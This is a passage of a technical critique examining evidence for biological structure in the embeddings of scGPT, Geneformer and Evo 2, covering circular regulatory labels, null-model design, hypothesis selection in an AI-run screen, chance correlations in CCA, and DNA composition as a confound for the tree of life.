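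Kendiukhov concludes that scGPT places a factor's activated targets and repressed targets in different positions. But the test uses TRRUST annotations to help predict regulatory edges, which TRRUST itself records. TRRUST gives a sign only to pairs it lists, so if the labels came from TRRUST and the features included the tested edge, the input would contain the answer. He doesn't specify which database supplied the labels for H123 or whether the features left out the tested edge. Labels from DoRothEA would only partly solve this problem, because the two databases overlap.

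Leaving out the tested edge wouldn't remove the problem either, because two heavily studied genes are more likely both to share a recorded regulator and to have a recorded edge between them. The splits don't prevent the problem, since the executor looks up the test pairs' annotations in TRRUST regardless of which genes the classifier trained on.

One of H123's two nulls shuffled the signs but kept each factor's targets. The other replaced the real regulatory patterns with decoys whose genes had a similar number of links, which should remove much of the advantage of well-studied genes. Both scrambled the annotations and left scGPT's geometry unchanged. The comparisons show that real annotations predict edges better than scrambled ones, which could be true even without scGPT. For example, activators of the same cellular programme may share many targets and also regulate each other, in which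 case the real signs alone would help predict edges.

The missing control would do the reverse, keeping the annotations and permuting the gene names among the embeddings. If the gain stayed near 0.094, it would come from TRRUST, whereas a drop to zero would mean that scGPT's geometry contributes. A more direct test of the claim about signs would use only the embeddings as input to predict whether each edge recorded in TRRUST activates or represses, for transcription factors left out of the classifier's training.

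### Larger effects, fewer passes

The brainstormer then tried to improve H123 with more biological information:

| Hypothesis | Annotation added to H123 | Groups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| H123 | none | all |
| H124 | STRING interactions | fewer than half |
| H127 | shared Gene Ontology terms | 2 of 9 |
| H130 | graded Gene Ontology similarity | 0 of 9 |
| H138 | "ontology sheaf" features | 0 of 9 |

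Over this series, the raw gain rose from 0.094 to 0.134. Kendiukhov calls the pattern paradoxical and explains that the new features were partly correlated with the structure the nulls preserve.

The null-gap disappeared even though the gain rose by 0.040, so the null's 95th percentile must have risen by even more, to roughly 0.134 or above. Interaction records and shared functions predict regulatory edges without scGPT, so if the nulls scramble only the signs and patterns from TRRUST, the scrambled runs keep the new annotations and improve too.

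This also suggests why H123 passed in every group. Its nulls scramble the TRRUST annotations, so any gain that comes from those annotations alone counts as a success. The later versions probably fail because their added annotations survive the scrambling. If so, the difference between passing in all groups and passing in none would depend on which annotations the null scrambles, and would tell us little about the embeddings.

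The series doesn't refute H123 either, because a real geometric signal could still account for part of the gain of 0.134. Comparing each version with a classifier that has the same annotations but no embeddings would test for this.

### What the strictest audit can and can't reject

The last hypothesis, H141, was the strict audit itself. The mean margin was −0.005, so on average the toughest null explained the signal. Three of nine groups had a positive margin, as did 15 of 25 rows. By cell set, the margins were:

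| Cells | Mean strict margin |
|---|---|
| Immune | +0.012 |
| Lung | −0.008 |
| External-lung | −0.023 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the robust signal is concentrated in immune tissue. He doesn't identify the audited signals or explain how three sets of cells and two splits produced nine groups. If the three positive groups are the immune ones and no group has more than three rows, at least 6 of the 15 positive rows must come from lung, which slightly complicates his conclusion.

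Taking the highest threshold is a sound way to test the claim that none of these nulls explains the effect. It needs no correction for the number of nulls, because every extra null makes the test harder to pass. But it reduces statistical power. If a real effect has an 80% chance of beating each of four nulls and the chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance of beating all four. In practice the nulls overlap, so the chance would be between 41% and 80%. A 95th percentile based on 20 shuffles is also noisy, and the highest of several noisy thresholds tends to be too high.

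A single unsuitable null can also cause a real effect to be rejected. A transcription factor that activates a gene tends to make the two coexpressed, so matching pairs by coexpression removes part of the regulatory signal along with the confounder. Even a perfect ring can fail against a rewiring null when the score is total persistence. A negative strict margin means only that at least one null reaches the observed gain, so interpreting it requires knowing which one.

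The audit is too lenient in other respects. None of its nulls controls for each gene's own expression level, which accounted for most of attention's agreement with TRRUST, and none uses scGPT with random weights. The positive margin in immune cells could therefore come from expression levels or from structure that an untrained scGPT would also show.

### Counting the survivors

Kendiukhov reports that of the 141 hypotheses, about 70 were negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 were at least directionally positive. About 27 of those 40 passed their primary null, and fewer than 15, roughly 10% of the total, passed the strict audit.

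The step from 40 to 27 may not be attrition at all. In the paper's chart of outcomes, the 27 belong to a smaller set of 111 hypotheses, along with 21 inconclusive and 63 negative ones. The other 30 are methodological variants that the chart leaves out. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the outcomes for those variants:

| Outcome | All 141 (approximate) | The 111 in the chart | Difference |
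|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Inconclusive | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Negative | 70 | 63 | 7 |

The differences add up to 29, close to the 30 missing variants, so the 13 hypotheses that seem to fail the primary null may be positive results that the chart omits. The text is also inconsistent, because it reports that at least 15 hypotheses with large effects failed strict nulls, but only 13 drop out at this step.

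The figure "fewer than 15" is even harder to trace. Kendiukhov cites the strict audit for it, but the audit reports margins for groups and rows and doesn't list any hypotheses that passed. His summary table marks seven entries as "Robust". One of them is the loop result, which failed every rewiring test, so it can't count as a survivor under a rule that requires a result to beat all the nulls at once. He writes that the project's public repository contains the raw results for all 141 hypotheses, so a recount should be possible. It would need to start with a list of the hypotheses that the executor tested against every null.

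He also infers from the 10% that only a small set of geometric properties carries real biological meaning. That inference requires the 141 hypotheses to be a fair sample of such properties, but the brainstormer didn't choose them by sampling. It tried nineteen methods of matching individual genes between scGPT and Geneformer, and all of them failed. If it had tried only three of those methods, the success rate for the whole screen would have been higher without any change in what scGPT has learned.

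### Choosing hypotheses after seeing the results

After H70, about halfway through the screen, the executor tested nearly every hypothesis as an improvement on the triangle defect. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general tendency of such loops, which refine whatever metric they optimise and drift from the original question. The paper's own loop records each prediction and its outcome on a card that agents can't edit, so they can't rewrite a failed hypothesis afterwards.

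The screen has a statistical problem in addition to the drift, because the brainstormer chose later hypotheses after reading results from the same three sets of cells that would test them. The surviving hypotheses are therefore a selected group. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading this can be, using pure noise. They generate 10,000 random attributes and random yes-or-no labels, with 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. An analyst keeps the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, takes the 500 strongest, and lets them vote on the label. The vote appears to be more than 63% accurate on both halves, but it is 50% accurate on fresh data because the labels are random.

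The held-out half fails as a test because it was used to choose the attributes. Something similar may have happened with H91, a combination of geometric features that gained 0.074 and was positive in 72 of 72 rows. Its features include geodesic distance, triangle defects and shared communities, all of which had already done well on the same cells. Cross-validation within H91 doesn't solve this, because the data used to validate the final classifier had already influenced the choice of features. Dwork and colleagues make this point about their own example.

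Kendiukhov describes the external-lung set as held out from all parameter tuning, but a finding counted as robust only if it also held in that set, and the brainstormer read the cumulative results. According to *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a holdout becomes part of the search when a researcher consults it repeatedly and revises the method each time. The kidney cells that Kendiukhov added for the journal version are a better test, and the loop result was weaker in those cells.

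One can work out how strict a correction would have to be. For any fixed history of earlier verdicts, the next hypothesis is as good as chosen in advance, so its p-value is valid. The chance of a false positive is then at most the significance threshold times the number of possible histories. With 140 earlier verdicts of pass or fail, there are 2¹⁴⁰ histories, and no correction is feasible. But if the loop had to stop at its third pass, the number of histories with at most two passes would be

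1 + 140 + (140 × 139)/2 = 9,871

The last hypothesis would then need a p-value below 0.05/9,871, or about 0.000005, which takes nearly 200,000 permutations, a demanding but possible number. Dwork and colleagues use this argument for one of their methods, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that improve themselves on a fixed benchmark. Both depend on the analyst seeing only the verdict. The brainstormer in the screen also saw the effect sizes, which reveal much more.

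These are worst-case bounds, and real overfitting is often milder. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* cites several studies in which researchers reused benchmarks heavily and overfitted less than the theory predicts. In *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for better ways to predict the properties of molecules, then froze each chosen method and scored it once on test data the agents had never seen. On one benchmark, the average relative improvement from changes to the model shrank from 0.041 to 0.003. On another, changes to the model kept an improvement of 0.042.

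Selection alone probably can't explain a gain as large and regular as H123's. The overlap with TRRUST is the more likely explanation. Selection could more easily explain the smaller gains, which are between 0.006 and 0.026.

A null model for the entire loop would measure the problem directly. The researcher would permute the gene names in the embeddings once, run the same two AI roles on the scrambled data for 52 iterations, and count the "robust" findings. If a version of H123 reappeared with a gain near 0.09, that would also settle the question of circularity.

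*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and had each agent fit 100 statistical models to the same survey over ten rounds and report one. The two groups began with nearly identical estimates and diverged as they chose new models based on earlier results. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the groups still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008 compared with 0.020 on the real data. Inspecting the agents' reports wouldn't have caught the problem, because 86% of the analyses across the study's four topics passed an AI review for major errors. Codex had no assigned belief in the screen, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to the screen. Each analysis in the study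 cost about $1.68, so repeating a whole search on scrambled data is affordable.

A later loop on scGPT, described in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), took a step in this direction. Its AI roles worked under pass criteria fixed in advance, and the first hypothesis to pass had a matching hypothesis that went through the same pipeline with a different biological target and failed. This shows that the pipeline doesn't pass every hypothesis, but one failure can't show how often a search through dozens of hypotheses would find a passing one by luck. According to *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), research on "AI scientists" has not yet systematically assessed how reliable these systems' findings are.

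### Why immune cells might stand out

The immune result also appeared outside the final audit. After adjustment for confounders, diffusion distance helped only in immune cells (H31), and two comparisons between scGPT and Geneformer also held only there (H48 and H62). These tests reuse the same embeddings, so they don't independently confirm one another. Both other datasets are from lung, so the contrast covers only two tissues.

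Kendiukhov offers two explanations. Immune cells such as T cells, B cells and myeloid cells have unusually distinct regulatory programmes, which could leave clearer clusters in the embeddings. Immune regulation is also better documented, so the lung results may look weak because the databases lack many of the relevant edges.

Missing edges would hardly shrink the effect itself. If a share *f* of the supposed non-edges are really undiscovered edges that score like the known ones, the measured AUROC is

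AUROC = (1 − *f*) × true AUROC + *f* × 0.5

If the true AUROC is 0.60 and 5% of unrecorded pairs are undiscovered edges, the measured AUROC is 0.595. Real edges are rare among unrecorded pairs, so *f* is probably small.

Poor annotation matters more through its effect on the null threshold, because scrambled scores spread more widely when few edges are recorded. If pairs are independent and non-edges are far more numerous, the 95th percentile of a scrambled AUROC is about 0.034 above chance with 200 recorded edges and 0.047 with 100. That difference of 0.013 is not much smaller than the 0.020 between the immune and lung margins. Having fewer recorded edges in lung could therefore turn a positive margin negative even if the signal were equally strong in both tissues.

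To separate the explanations, a researcher could take genes active in both tissues and score the same recorded edges with both the immune and the lung embeddings. The researcher could also delete immune edges at random until both tissues had the same number, and repeat the audit on many lists thinned this way.

| Test | If immune programmes are more distinct | If immune genes are better annotated |
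|---|---|---|
| Same edges scored in both tissues | Immune embeddings still do better | The difference disappears |
| Immune edges thinned to match lung | The immune effect stays larger | The margins become similar |

Both tests should use the same number of cells, because averages over more cells are less noisy. Even with a shared edge list, the immune embeddings could do better because of how biologists built the database, since many recorded edges may come from experiments on immune cells and may not operate in the lung. Knocking down the same transcription factors in immune and lung cells would provide a record for each tissue that doesn't depend on which genes researchers have preferred to study.

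## Agreement between scGPT and Geneformer

A pattern found in only one model may be a quirk of that model. scGPT and Geneformer have different architectures and were trained separately, so Kendiukhov argues that an arrangement of genes found in both "almost certainly reflects real biology". In the 141-hypothesis screen, he ranks this agreement as the most robust evidence.

Kendiukhov's figures seem to conflict, though. One alignment method matched 72% of genes correctly between the two models, while 19 others matched fewer than 1%. In the spectral study, he found a raw similarity of 0.825 between the two sets of embeddings, but a permutation test gave p > 0.3.

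### Alignment with the gene matches supplied

The embeddings can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because the two models' vectors differ in length and each network's axes are arbitrary, so the researcher has to align the two sets first. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* lists 512 dimensions for scGPT and 1,152 for the large Geneformer. For the screen, Kendiukhov ran the same Tabula Sapiens tissues through both models, averaged each gene's vectors over cells, and kept the genes in both vocabularies, typically 320 per tissue. He then reduced each set of vectors to 10 to 20 principal components.

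Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection R that brings one table, X, as close as possible to the other, Y:

minimise ‖XR − Y‖², where RᵀR = I

Each row of X must belong to the same gene as the corresponding row of Y, so the method starts with the gene matches. A rotation leaves all distances within X unchanged.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) also starts with matched rows, but it can stretch the data as well as rotate them. It finds a direction *a* in X and a direction *b* in Y such that the genes' positions along the two, Xa and Yb, correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. A high canonical correlation therefore doesn't mean that the two clouds have the same shape. If Geneformer's cloud were scGPT's cloud stretched tenfold along one axis, every canonical correlation would be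 1.

After each fit, Kendiukhov took each gene's vector from one model and checked whether the nearest vector from the other model belonged to the same gene. A random guess among 320 genes is right 0.3% of the time.

| Comparison | Gene matches given to the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | All genes in the fit | Mean correlation 0.80, 72% retrieved |
| Procrustes | All genes in the fit | 40% retrieved |
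| Unseeded optimal transport | None | Under 1% retrieved |
| Seeded optimal transport | Some | Under 1% retrieved |
| Others among the 19 | Mostly not stated | Under 1% retrieved |
| Raw similarity (spectral study) | No fit | 0.825, p > 0.3 |

Most of the conflict comes from comparing two different tasks. In its standard form, Gromov–Wasserstein transport, one of the 19 methods, matches genes between two unlabelled point clouds using only the distances within each cloud. CCA and Procrustes start with the genes already matched. This difference is a weaker explanation for the failure of the seeded version of optimal transport, which started with some known pairs, though Kendiukhov doesn't say how many.

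He also doesn't say whether the 72% and the 40% were computed on genes left out of the fit. If the map was fitted and scored on the same genes, the scores measure how well it can fit known pairs, which is easier than placing a new gene.

### What CCA finds in unrelated data

CCA picks the combinations of dimensions that correlate most strongly, so it finds some correlation even between tables of random numbers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives a formula that can be used to calculate the size of this effect. For two unrelated tables of *n* genes, with d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, the squared correlations between all pairs of dimensions across the tables add up to d₁d₂/(*n* − 1) on average. With 320 genes and 20 dimensions in each table, the sum is 400/319, or 1.25. Dividing by the 20 canonical correlations gives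 a mean square of 0.063 and a root-mean-square of 0.25.

The largest correlation is higher. For two tables of *d* dimensions, random matrix theory puts it near

2√(c(1 − c)), where c = d/n

Here *c* is 20/320 = 0.0625, so the largest correlation is about 0.48. With 10 dimensions on each side, the two figures fall to 0.18 and 0.35. The test would be useless without any reduction, because scGPT's 512 dimensions outnumber the 320 genes and CCA could fit any data perfectly, with every correlation equal to 1.

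The reported 0.80 is well above all of these values, whether it averages all the canonical correlations or only the largest one from each tissue. Overfitting doesn't explain the 72% retrieval score either. By a rough calculation, CCA fitted to unrelated data of this size would retrieve about 3% of the genes it was fitted on, which is ten times better than guessing but far below 72%. So the two sets of embeddings do share a lot of information.

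The p-value adds little to this. Kendiukhov reports a combined p of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ across the three sets of cells, but his summary table gives p < 10⁻⁵, which is inconsistent. Fisher's method gives the first value if the real score beat all 160 shuffles in each set, which would make it the lowest the test could produce. The method also treats three comparisons of the same two networks as independent.

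Gröger and colleagues identify two further problems with such comparisons. The first is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best pair, which raises the score even for random data. scGPT's 12 layers and Geneformer's 18 make 216 pairs, and Kendiukhov doesn't say which pair he used or how he chose it. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the gene matches, with the same shuffle for every layer, and searching again for the best pair. The best scores from repeated shuffles form the null distribution.

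The other problem is that a permutation test assumes interchangeable samples, but genes come in coexpressed groups. Suppose the 320 genes form 32 tight groups that are the same in both models, but each model arranges the groups at random. CCA would then have 32 independent points to fit in 20 dimensions, and the typical correlation would be √(20/31), or 0.80. An ordinary shuffle of gene names would not account for this because it breaks up the groups.

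This extreme case can't be the full explanation, because with ten genes in each group the retrieval rate would be about 10%. A milder version could still account for part of the agreement. To rule it out, a researcher could fit the alignment on some groups of coexpressed genes and score it on others.

### A high similarity that chance can match

The 0.825 in the spectral study is instead a cosine, which requires two vectors of equal length, so Kendiukhov must have transformed the embeddings first, but he doesn't describe how. One common approach is to compute the similarity between every pair of genes within each model, then take the cosine between the two lists of similarities.

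Such a cosine can be high for unrelated models. If the similarities in both lists have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the lists have nothing else in common, the expected cosine is about

m² / (m² + s²)

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.23, this gives 0.825. Shuffling the genes would leave the value almost unchanged, which would explain the failed permutation test. Subtracting the mean from each list first would remove the problem.

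A comparison of DNA models has the same problem. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) compared Evo 2 with GenomeOcean, a model trained on DNA from environmental and human-associated microbes. Wu fitted linear maps between the two models' vectors on 20,000 stretches of bacterial and archaeal DNA and tested them on 5,000 held-out stretches. The mean cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.997 when mapping from GenomeOcean to Evo 2 and 0.922 in the other direction.

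But a GenomeOcean with random weights also mapped to Evo 2 with high similarity. Evo 2's vectors cluster around one common vector, so a map can score well by always predicting that vector. The 0.997 is therefore weak evidence. The 0.922 is stronger evidence, because mapping from Evo 2 to the random GenomeOcean worked poorly. Maps between the two trained models also carried over from one kind of DNA to another, such as from human to microbial, while the random model's maps did not.

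The spectral study also differs from the screen in that its Geneformer vectors appear to be static, meaning the model looks them up for each gene before processing any cell. The screen used vectors that had passed through the network together with the rest of a cell's genes. The failed test in one study doesn't contradict the success in the other, because they compared different embeddings with different measures and only the screen fitted an alignment.

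### Whether the models agree on shape but not placement

Kendiukhov takes the two sets of retrieval scores to show that the models agree on the shape of gene space but place individual genes differently within it. He concludes that single genes cannot be translated between the models, and calls this intrinsic to the models.

Taken strictly, the two halves of that claim contradict each other. If all distances between genes were the same in both models, a single rotation or reflection would map every gene in one model onto the same gene in the other. You could even match the genes without labels, using only the distances, unless their arrangement was symmetrical. For example, you can identify each corner of a triangle from the distances if its sides are 3, 4 and 5, but not if they are all equal.

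A weaker version is possible, in which the distances agree only approximately. Two genes in a tight group can swap places with almost no effect on any distance, so a method without labels would find the right region but the wrong gene. Unlabelled matching is also a hard search problem, so a method can fail even when a good match exists. The 19 failures therefore show only that these methods didn't find the matches, not that the models place genes differently. If the 72% holds for genes left out of the fit, gene-level translation mostly works.

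The evidence for a shared shape is also weaker than it looks. Kendiukhov reports a rank correlation of 0.75 between the two models' gene distances, but he seems to have measured it after CCA had stretched both sets of embeddings to match each other. Procrustes doesn't stretch the embeddings, so its 40% retrieval is better evidence about shape, though the same doubt about held-out genes applies.

Another attempt at matching compared how genes respond to simulated changes in the input. It reached a rank correlation of 0.73 and passed its null test in both sets of lung cells, but it failed in immune cells. In a follow-up with several seeds, only two of nine tests passed.

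Work on image and language models suggests a more useful distinction, between global similarity and agreement on nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues re-examined the hypothesis that more capable networks converge on one common representation of the world, comparing 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. A standard measure of global similarity rose with the language model's ability, but the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration against shuffled pairs. For a measure of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

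They concluded that the models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on global geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changed both the scale and the kind of relation. They added a global measure that finds the shortest set of links joining all the items in each model, then counts the links both models share, ignoring their lengths. This agreement also survived calibration, but it weakened when the shared links had to have similar lengths.

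scGPT and Geneformer might agree on which genes are neighbours but disagree on how far apart they are. Measuring neighbour overlap would test this directly, without a fitted alignment. With 10 neighbours per gene among 320 genes, the overlap expected by chance is 10/319, or 3.1%, however many dimensions the embeddings have.

### From agreement to biology

scGPT and Geneformer could agree because they were trained on some of the same data. Kendiukhov states that their training datasets were different, but he doesn't report checking how much they overlap. We don't know how many cells or studies the datasets share, so we can't yet treat the two models' results as independent evidence.

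Even if scGPT and Geneformer had been trained on separate data, their agreement wouldn't show that they had learned more than coexpression and measurement artefacts. Coexpression is mostly the same across collections of human cells, so both models could learn it from separate data. It is biological, but a simple correlation table already contains it. Sequencing methods also miss weakly expressed genes in similar ways across studies, so both models could share that artefact.

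In the screen, the models also received the same cells at test time. Both models' inputs depend on expression, so some agreement could exist before training. Expression level alone is unlikely to produce all of it. If a gene's mean expression, variance and dropout rate accounted for three perfect canonical correlations and the other 17 were at the chance average of about 0.2, the mean would be 0.32. Coexpression has many more dimensions and could plausibly account for most of the 0.80.

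Static vectors don't depend on any input cell, so comparing them avoids the problem of shared test cells. In the spectral study, proteins that interact according to STRING also lay close together in Geneformer's static vectors, but the B-cell cluster found in scGPT was absent. The STRING result is perhaps the best evidence here for something learned in training, although STRING uses coexpression as evidence for interactions. The reported p-value of 7.8 × 10⁻¹²⁷ was probably calculated as if overlapping gene pairs were independent.

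Agreement between the two models can also come from the annotation databases. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) examined pairs of internal features in which one affects the other. In both models, about 53% of the pairs shared a biological annotation. The paper attributes this figure to how the databases are organised, which would lead about half of such pairs to share at least one term.

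Kendiukhov also found that the same geometric feature, centred cosine similarity, ranked first for both models in all three sets of cells (p = 0.037). The p-value is 1/27, the chance of picking the right one of three options three times in a row. It is valid only if the three sets are independent, but two of them come from lung.

A stricter test would give each model cells from different donors and studies, and remove expression level and the main coexpression patterns from both sets of embeddings before the fit. It would also include untrained versions of both networks.

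Comparing models that take different kinds of data as input would be a stronger test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports significant alignment among 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, some of which take text strings as input and others three-dimensional structures. The equivalent here would be to align scGPT's gene embeddings with ESM-2's embeddings of the proteins those genes encode. ESM-2 was not trained on expression counts, so shared cells or sequencing artefacts couldn't explain any agreement between the two models.

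## The tree of life in Evo 2

Databases of gene regulation have many gaps, which makes every test of scGPT and Geneformer less clear. Goodfire's claim about Evo 2 can be checked against a more reliable reference, the bacterial family tree in the Genome Taxonomy Database (GTDB). The distance between two species on this tree is the total length of the branches that connect them, which is proportional to the number of mutational differences in 120 marker genes.

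Goodfire reports that distances between species in Evo 2's embeddings track these tree distances. The correlation is probably real, but simple DNA statistics, such as the share of the letters G and C, also follow the tree. It is not yet known whether the embeddings contain any information about ancestry beyond these statistics.

### Path distance through 2,400 species

Goodfire took its averaged species vectors from layer 24 because simple classifiers predicted a species' taxonomic group best from that layer. The angle between two species' vectors mostly increased with their distance on the tree, but not linearly.

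Goodfire then linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected the whole graph. The path distance between two species is the sum of the angles along the shortest chain of links between them. This distance rose roughly in proportion to tree distance, except at the largest distances. Nearly all pairs at those distances include Mycoplasmatales, an order of bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes. Goodfire concludes that the species lie on a curved surface and that distance along this surface reflects evolutionary distance.

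Random drift would produce much the same picture. Suppose each of a vector's *m* coordinates changes at random as a lineage evolves, with variance σ² per unit of branch length. For two species *x* and *y* separated by branch length *d*, the expected squared distance is

E|x − y|² = mσ²d

so the straight-line distance grows with √*d*. Take three species in a row with a branch length of 1 between neighbours, in units where neighbours are 1 apart. The two end species are about 1.41 apart in a straight line, but 2 apart by way of the middle one, which equals their tree distance. Path distance would look linear and the surface would look curved, even though only drift shaped the vectors. Living species sit at the tips of branches and not in rows, so real paths are less tidy. Still, any property of DNA that drifts along the tree could create this kind of curvature, whatever the network has learned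 about ancestry.

### A subspace fitted to the tree

Goodfire also looked for a flat version of the tree. It trained a linear map that reduces each species' vector to 10 numbers, so that the angles between the reduced vectors match the tree distances as closely as possible. A second, weaker term in the training objective rewards keeping enough information to reconstruct the original vectors. For the species used in training, the predicted and actual tree distances had a correlation of 0.98.

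That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a linear map could also reach 0.98 with random vectors. The vectors in the 32-layer version of Evo 2 have 4,096 dimensions, so a map to ten dimensions has 40,960 adjustable weights for about 2,400 species. With fewer species than dimensions, a linear map can in general send every species to any position. Goodfire's fit shows that positions in ten dimensions can match the tree distances this well, and a map could place 2,400 random vectors in those same positions.

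The ten dimensions also hold about 70% of the variance in the embeddings, a result that is harder to get from random vectors. Ten directions in random vectors of this size would hold little more than 1%. A fairer comparison would be with the ten largest principal components, since real embeddings usually concentrate their variance in a few directions.

The other result is from a clade hold-out. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. In each run, Goodfire left out about 20 clades, each with about 24 species, or roughly 1% of the total, and fitted the map to the rest. The correlation for the left-out species was about 0.9. When Goodfire left out species without regard to clade, the score was about as high as in training, presumably because most of them had close relatives in the training set. The clade hold-out is therefore the better test. But the clades were small enough that their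 sister groups could stay in the training set, so the result doesn't show that the map would work for a new phylum.

### Short words of DNA also follow the tree

Goodfire's random 4,000-letter windows rarely contain the same gene in two species, but averaging over them reveals whatever is typical of the whole genome. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) points out that, in another kind of network, the average is just the base composition if the vector at each position represents only its letter. If the vector represents the last four letters, the average gives the frequencies of all 256 four-letter words.

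Covering 5% of a genome of 4 million letters would take about 50 windows. Goodfire averaged over the second half of each window, which would total about 100,000 letters. A typical four-letter word would appear about 390 times in those letters, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 5%.

Such frequencies differ between lineages. In *Agrobacterium*, a genus of soil bacteria, *Evaluation of sequence-based tools to gather more insight* found that GC content (the share of bases that are G or C) closely followed the evolutionary tree. Pagel's lambda was 0.976, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the tree and 1 means the pattern random drift would produce. A second index, Blomberg's K, was close to zero but statistically significant.

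Codon use is another candidate. A codon is three letters that specify an amino acid, and species differ in which equivalent codons they prefer. Codon use did not separate most of the *Agrobacterium* groups, so it may be less useful for telling close relatives apart. Across wider groups, *An Alignment Free Framework for Taxonomic Inference From Codon and Codon‐Pair Usage* uses codon frequencies and GC content to infer the taxonomy of organisms from bacteria to eukaryotes.

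Goodfire suggests this explanation too, comparing these statistics to an author's writing style. The main direction in its subspace correlated with the frequencies of certain codons. Goodfire also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict a species' position in the subspace from the genome-wide frequencies of the 340 possible DNA sequences of one to four letters. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual positions. Goodfire doesn't say whether it tested the predictions on species left out of training, which matters because XGBoost can fit its training data very closely.

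If the correlation of 0.9 holds for new species, word frequencies account for about 81% of the variance in the subspace (0.9²). The remaining 19% could be finer information about ancestry, or noise.

### The comparison that is still missing

To separate the two explanations, a researcher would represent each species by a vector of its 340 word frequencies and process it in the same way as the Evo 2 vector, including the neighbour graph, the learned subspace and the clade hold-outs. If the frequencies alone reached about 0.9 on held-out clades, Goodfire's result would not be evidence that Evo 2 represents ancestry beyond composition. A score of only 0.6 would mean that the embeddings contain information beyond these frequencies.

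Goodfire's figures hint at the answer. If *x* correlates with *y* at 0.9 and *y* with *z* at 0.98, the correlation between *x* and *z* must be at least

0.9 × 0.98 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.98²)) ≈ 0.80

This would put the correlation between the word frequencies and the tree at 0.80 or more. The bound isn't strict, because the 0.9 refers to positions in the subspace and the 0.98 to distances between species, but it suggests that the frequencies would correlate well with the tree.

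Nobody seems to have published the comparison for this tree, although it would take little compute. In work on viruses, *Protein Set Transformer* already uses the frequencies of four-letter words as genome embeddings, alongside embeddings from a DNA model. The closest test involving Evo 2 is in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026), which compares five DNA models with the frequencies of six-letter words on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters and splice sites. The frequencies beat the embeddings of a smaller Evo 2, with 1 billion weights, on 52 of the tasks.

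When Civale and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies and Evo 2's embeddings together, it did better than with word frequencies alone on 8 tasks and worse on 48. Extra information shouldn't make an ideal classifier worse, so part of this decline probably comes from the difficulty of handling thousands of extra inputs. The same procedure did show a benefit for another model, NTv3, whose embeddings improved performance on 46 tasks.

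One of their results seems to count against the composition explanation. A linear model based on the frequencies of six-letter DNA strings explained only 17% of the variance in Evo 2's embeddings on a typical task. But those embeddings come from the last layer of the smaller model, and they describe single sequences, whose local content hasn't been averaged away. None of the tasks concerned ancestry, so although the study shows that a composition baseline is needed, it doesn't establish what that baseline would show for bacteria.

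Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested ancestry directly, but for families of related proteins, in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*. They built trees from distances between embeddings and compared the branching with published trees, using a score that is 0 when two trees have the same branching. Evo 2 scored 0.84 on both collections of trees. Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two sequences differ, scored better, at 0.75. This shows that plain distances between Evo 2's embeddings can be a poor guide to a tree. It doesn't contradict Goodfire, which averaged over whole genomes and fitted a subspace. The branching score is also a useful second measure, because distances can correlate well with a tree and still give the wrong branching.

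Civale and colleagues use a null model that would suit Goodfire's data well. They shuffle each DNA sequence while keeping the exact count of every six-letter word. With two-letter words, for example, ACAGA could become AGACA, because both contain AC, CA, AG and GA once each. Civale and colleagues don't report this test for Evo 2, but a researcher could shuffle Goodfire's windows in the same way, keeping the count of every four-letter word, and run them through the network again. If the tree still appeared, composition would be enough to produce it. If the tree disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the shuffle destroys genes and Evo 2 may process such unnatural DNA differently.

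Other researchers already treat species composition as a confounder when they study Evo 2. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses a classifier to detect antibiotic-resistance genes and matches the negative examples so that the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the species.

### Nearly three million pairs from 2,400 species

With 2,400 species there are 2,400 × 2,399 / 2 = 2,878,800 pairs. These pairs are not independent observations, because each species appears in 2,399 of them and an unusual vector for one species affects all 2,399. A test that treated the pairs as independent would count a correlation of 0.0012 as significant at the 5% level.

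Related species aren't independent samples either. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) explains this with biologist Joe Felsenstein's 1985 argument. If two ancestors each have 100 identical descendant species, the effective sample size is 2.

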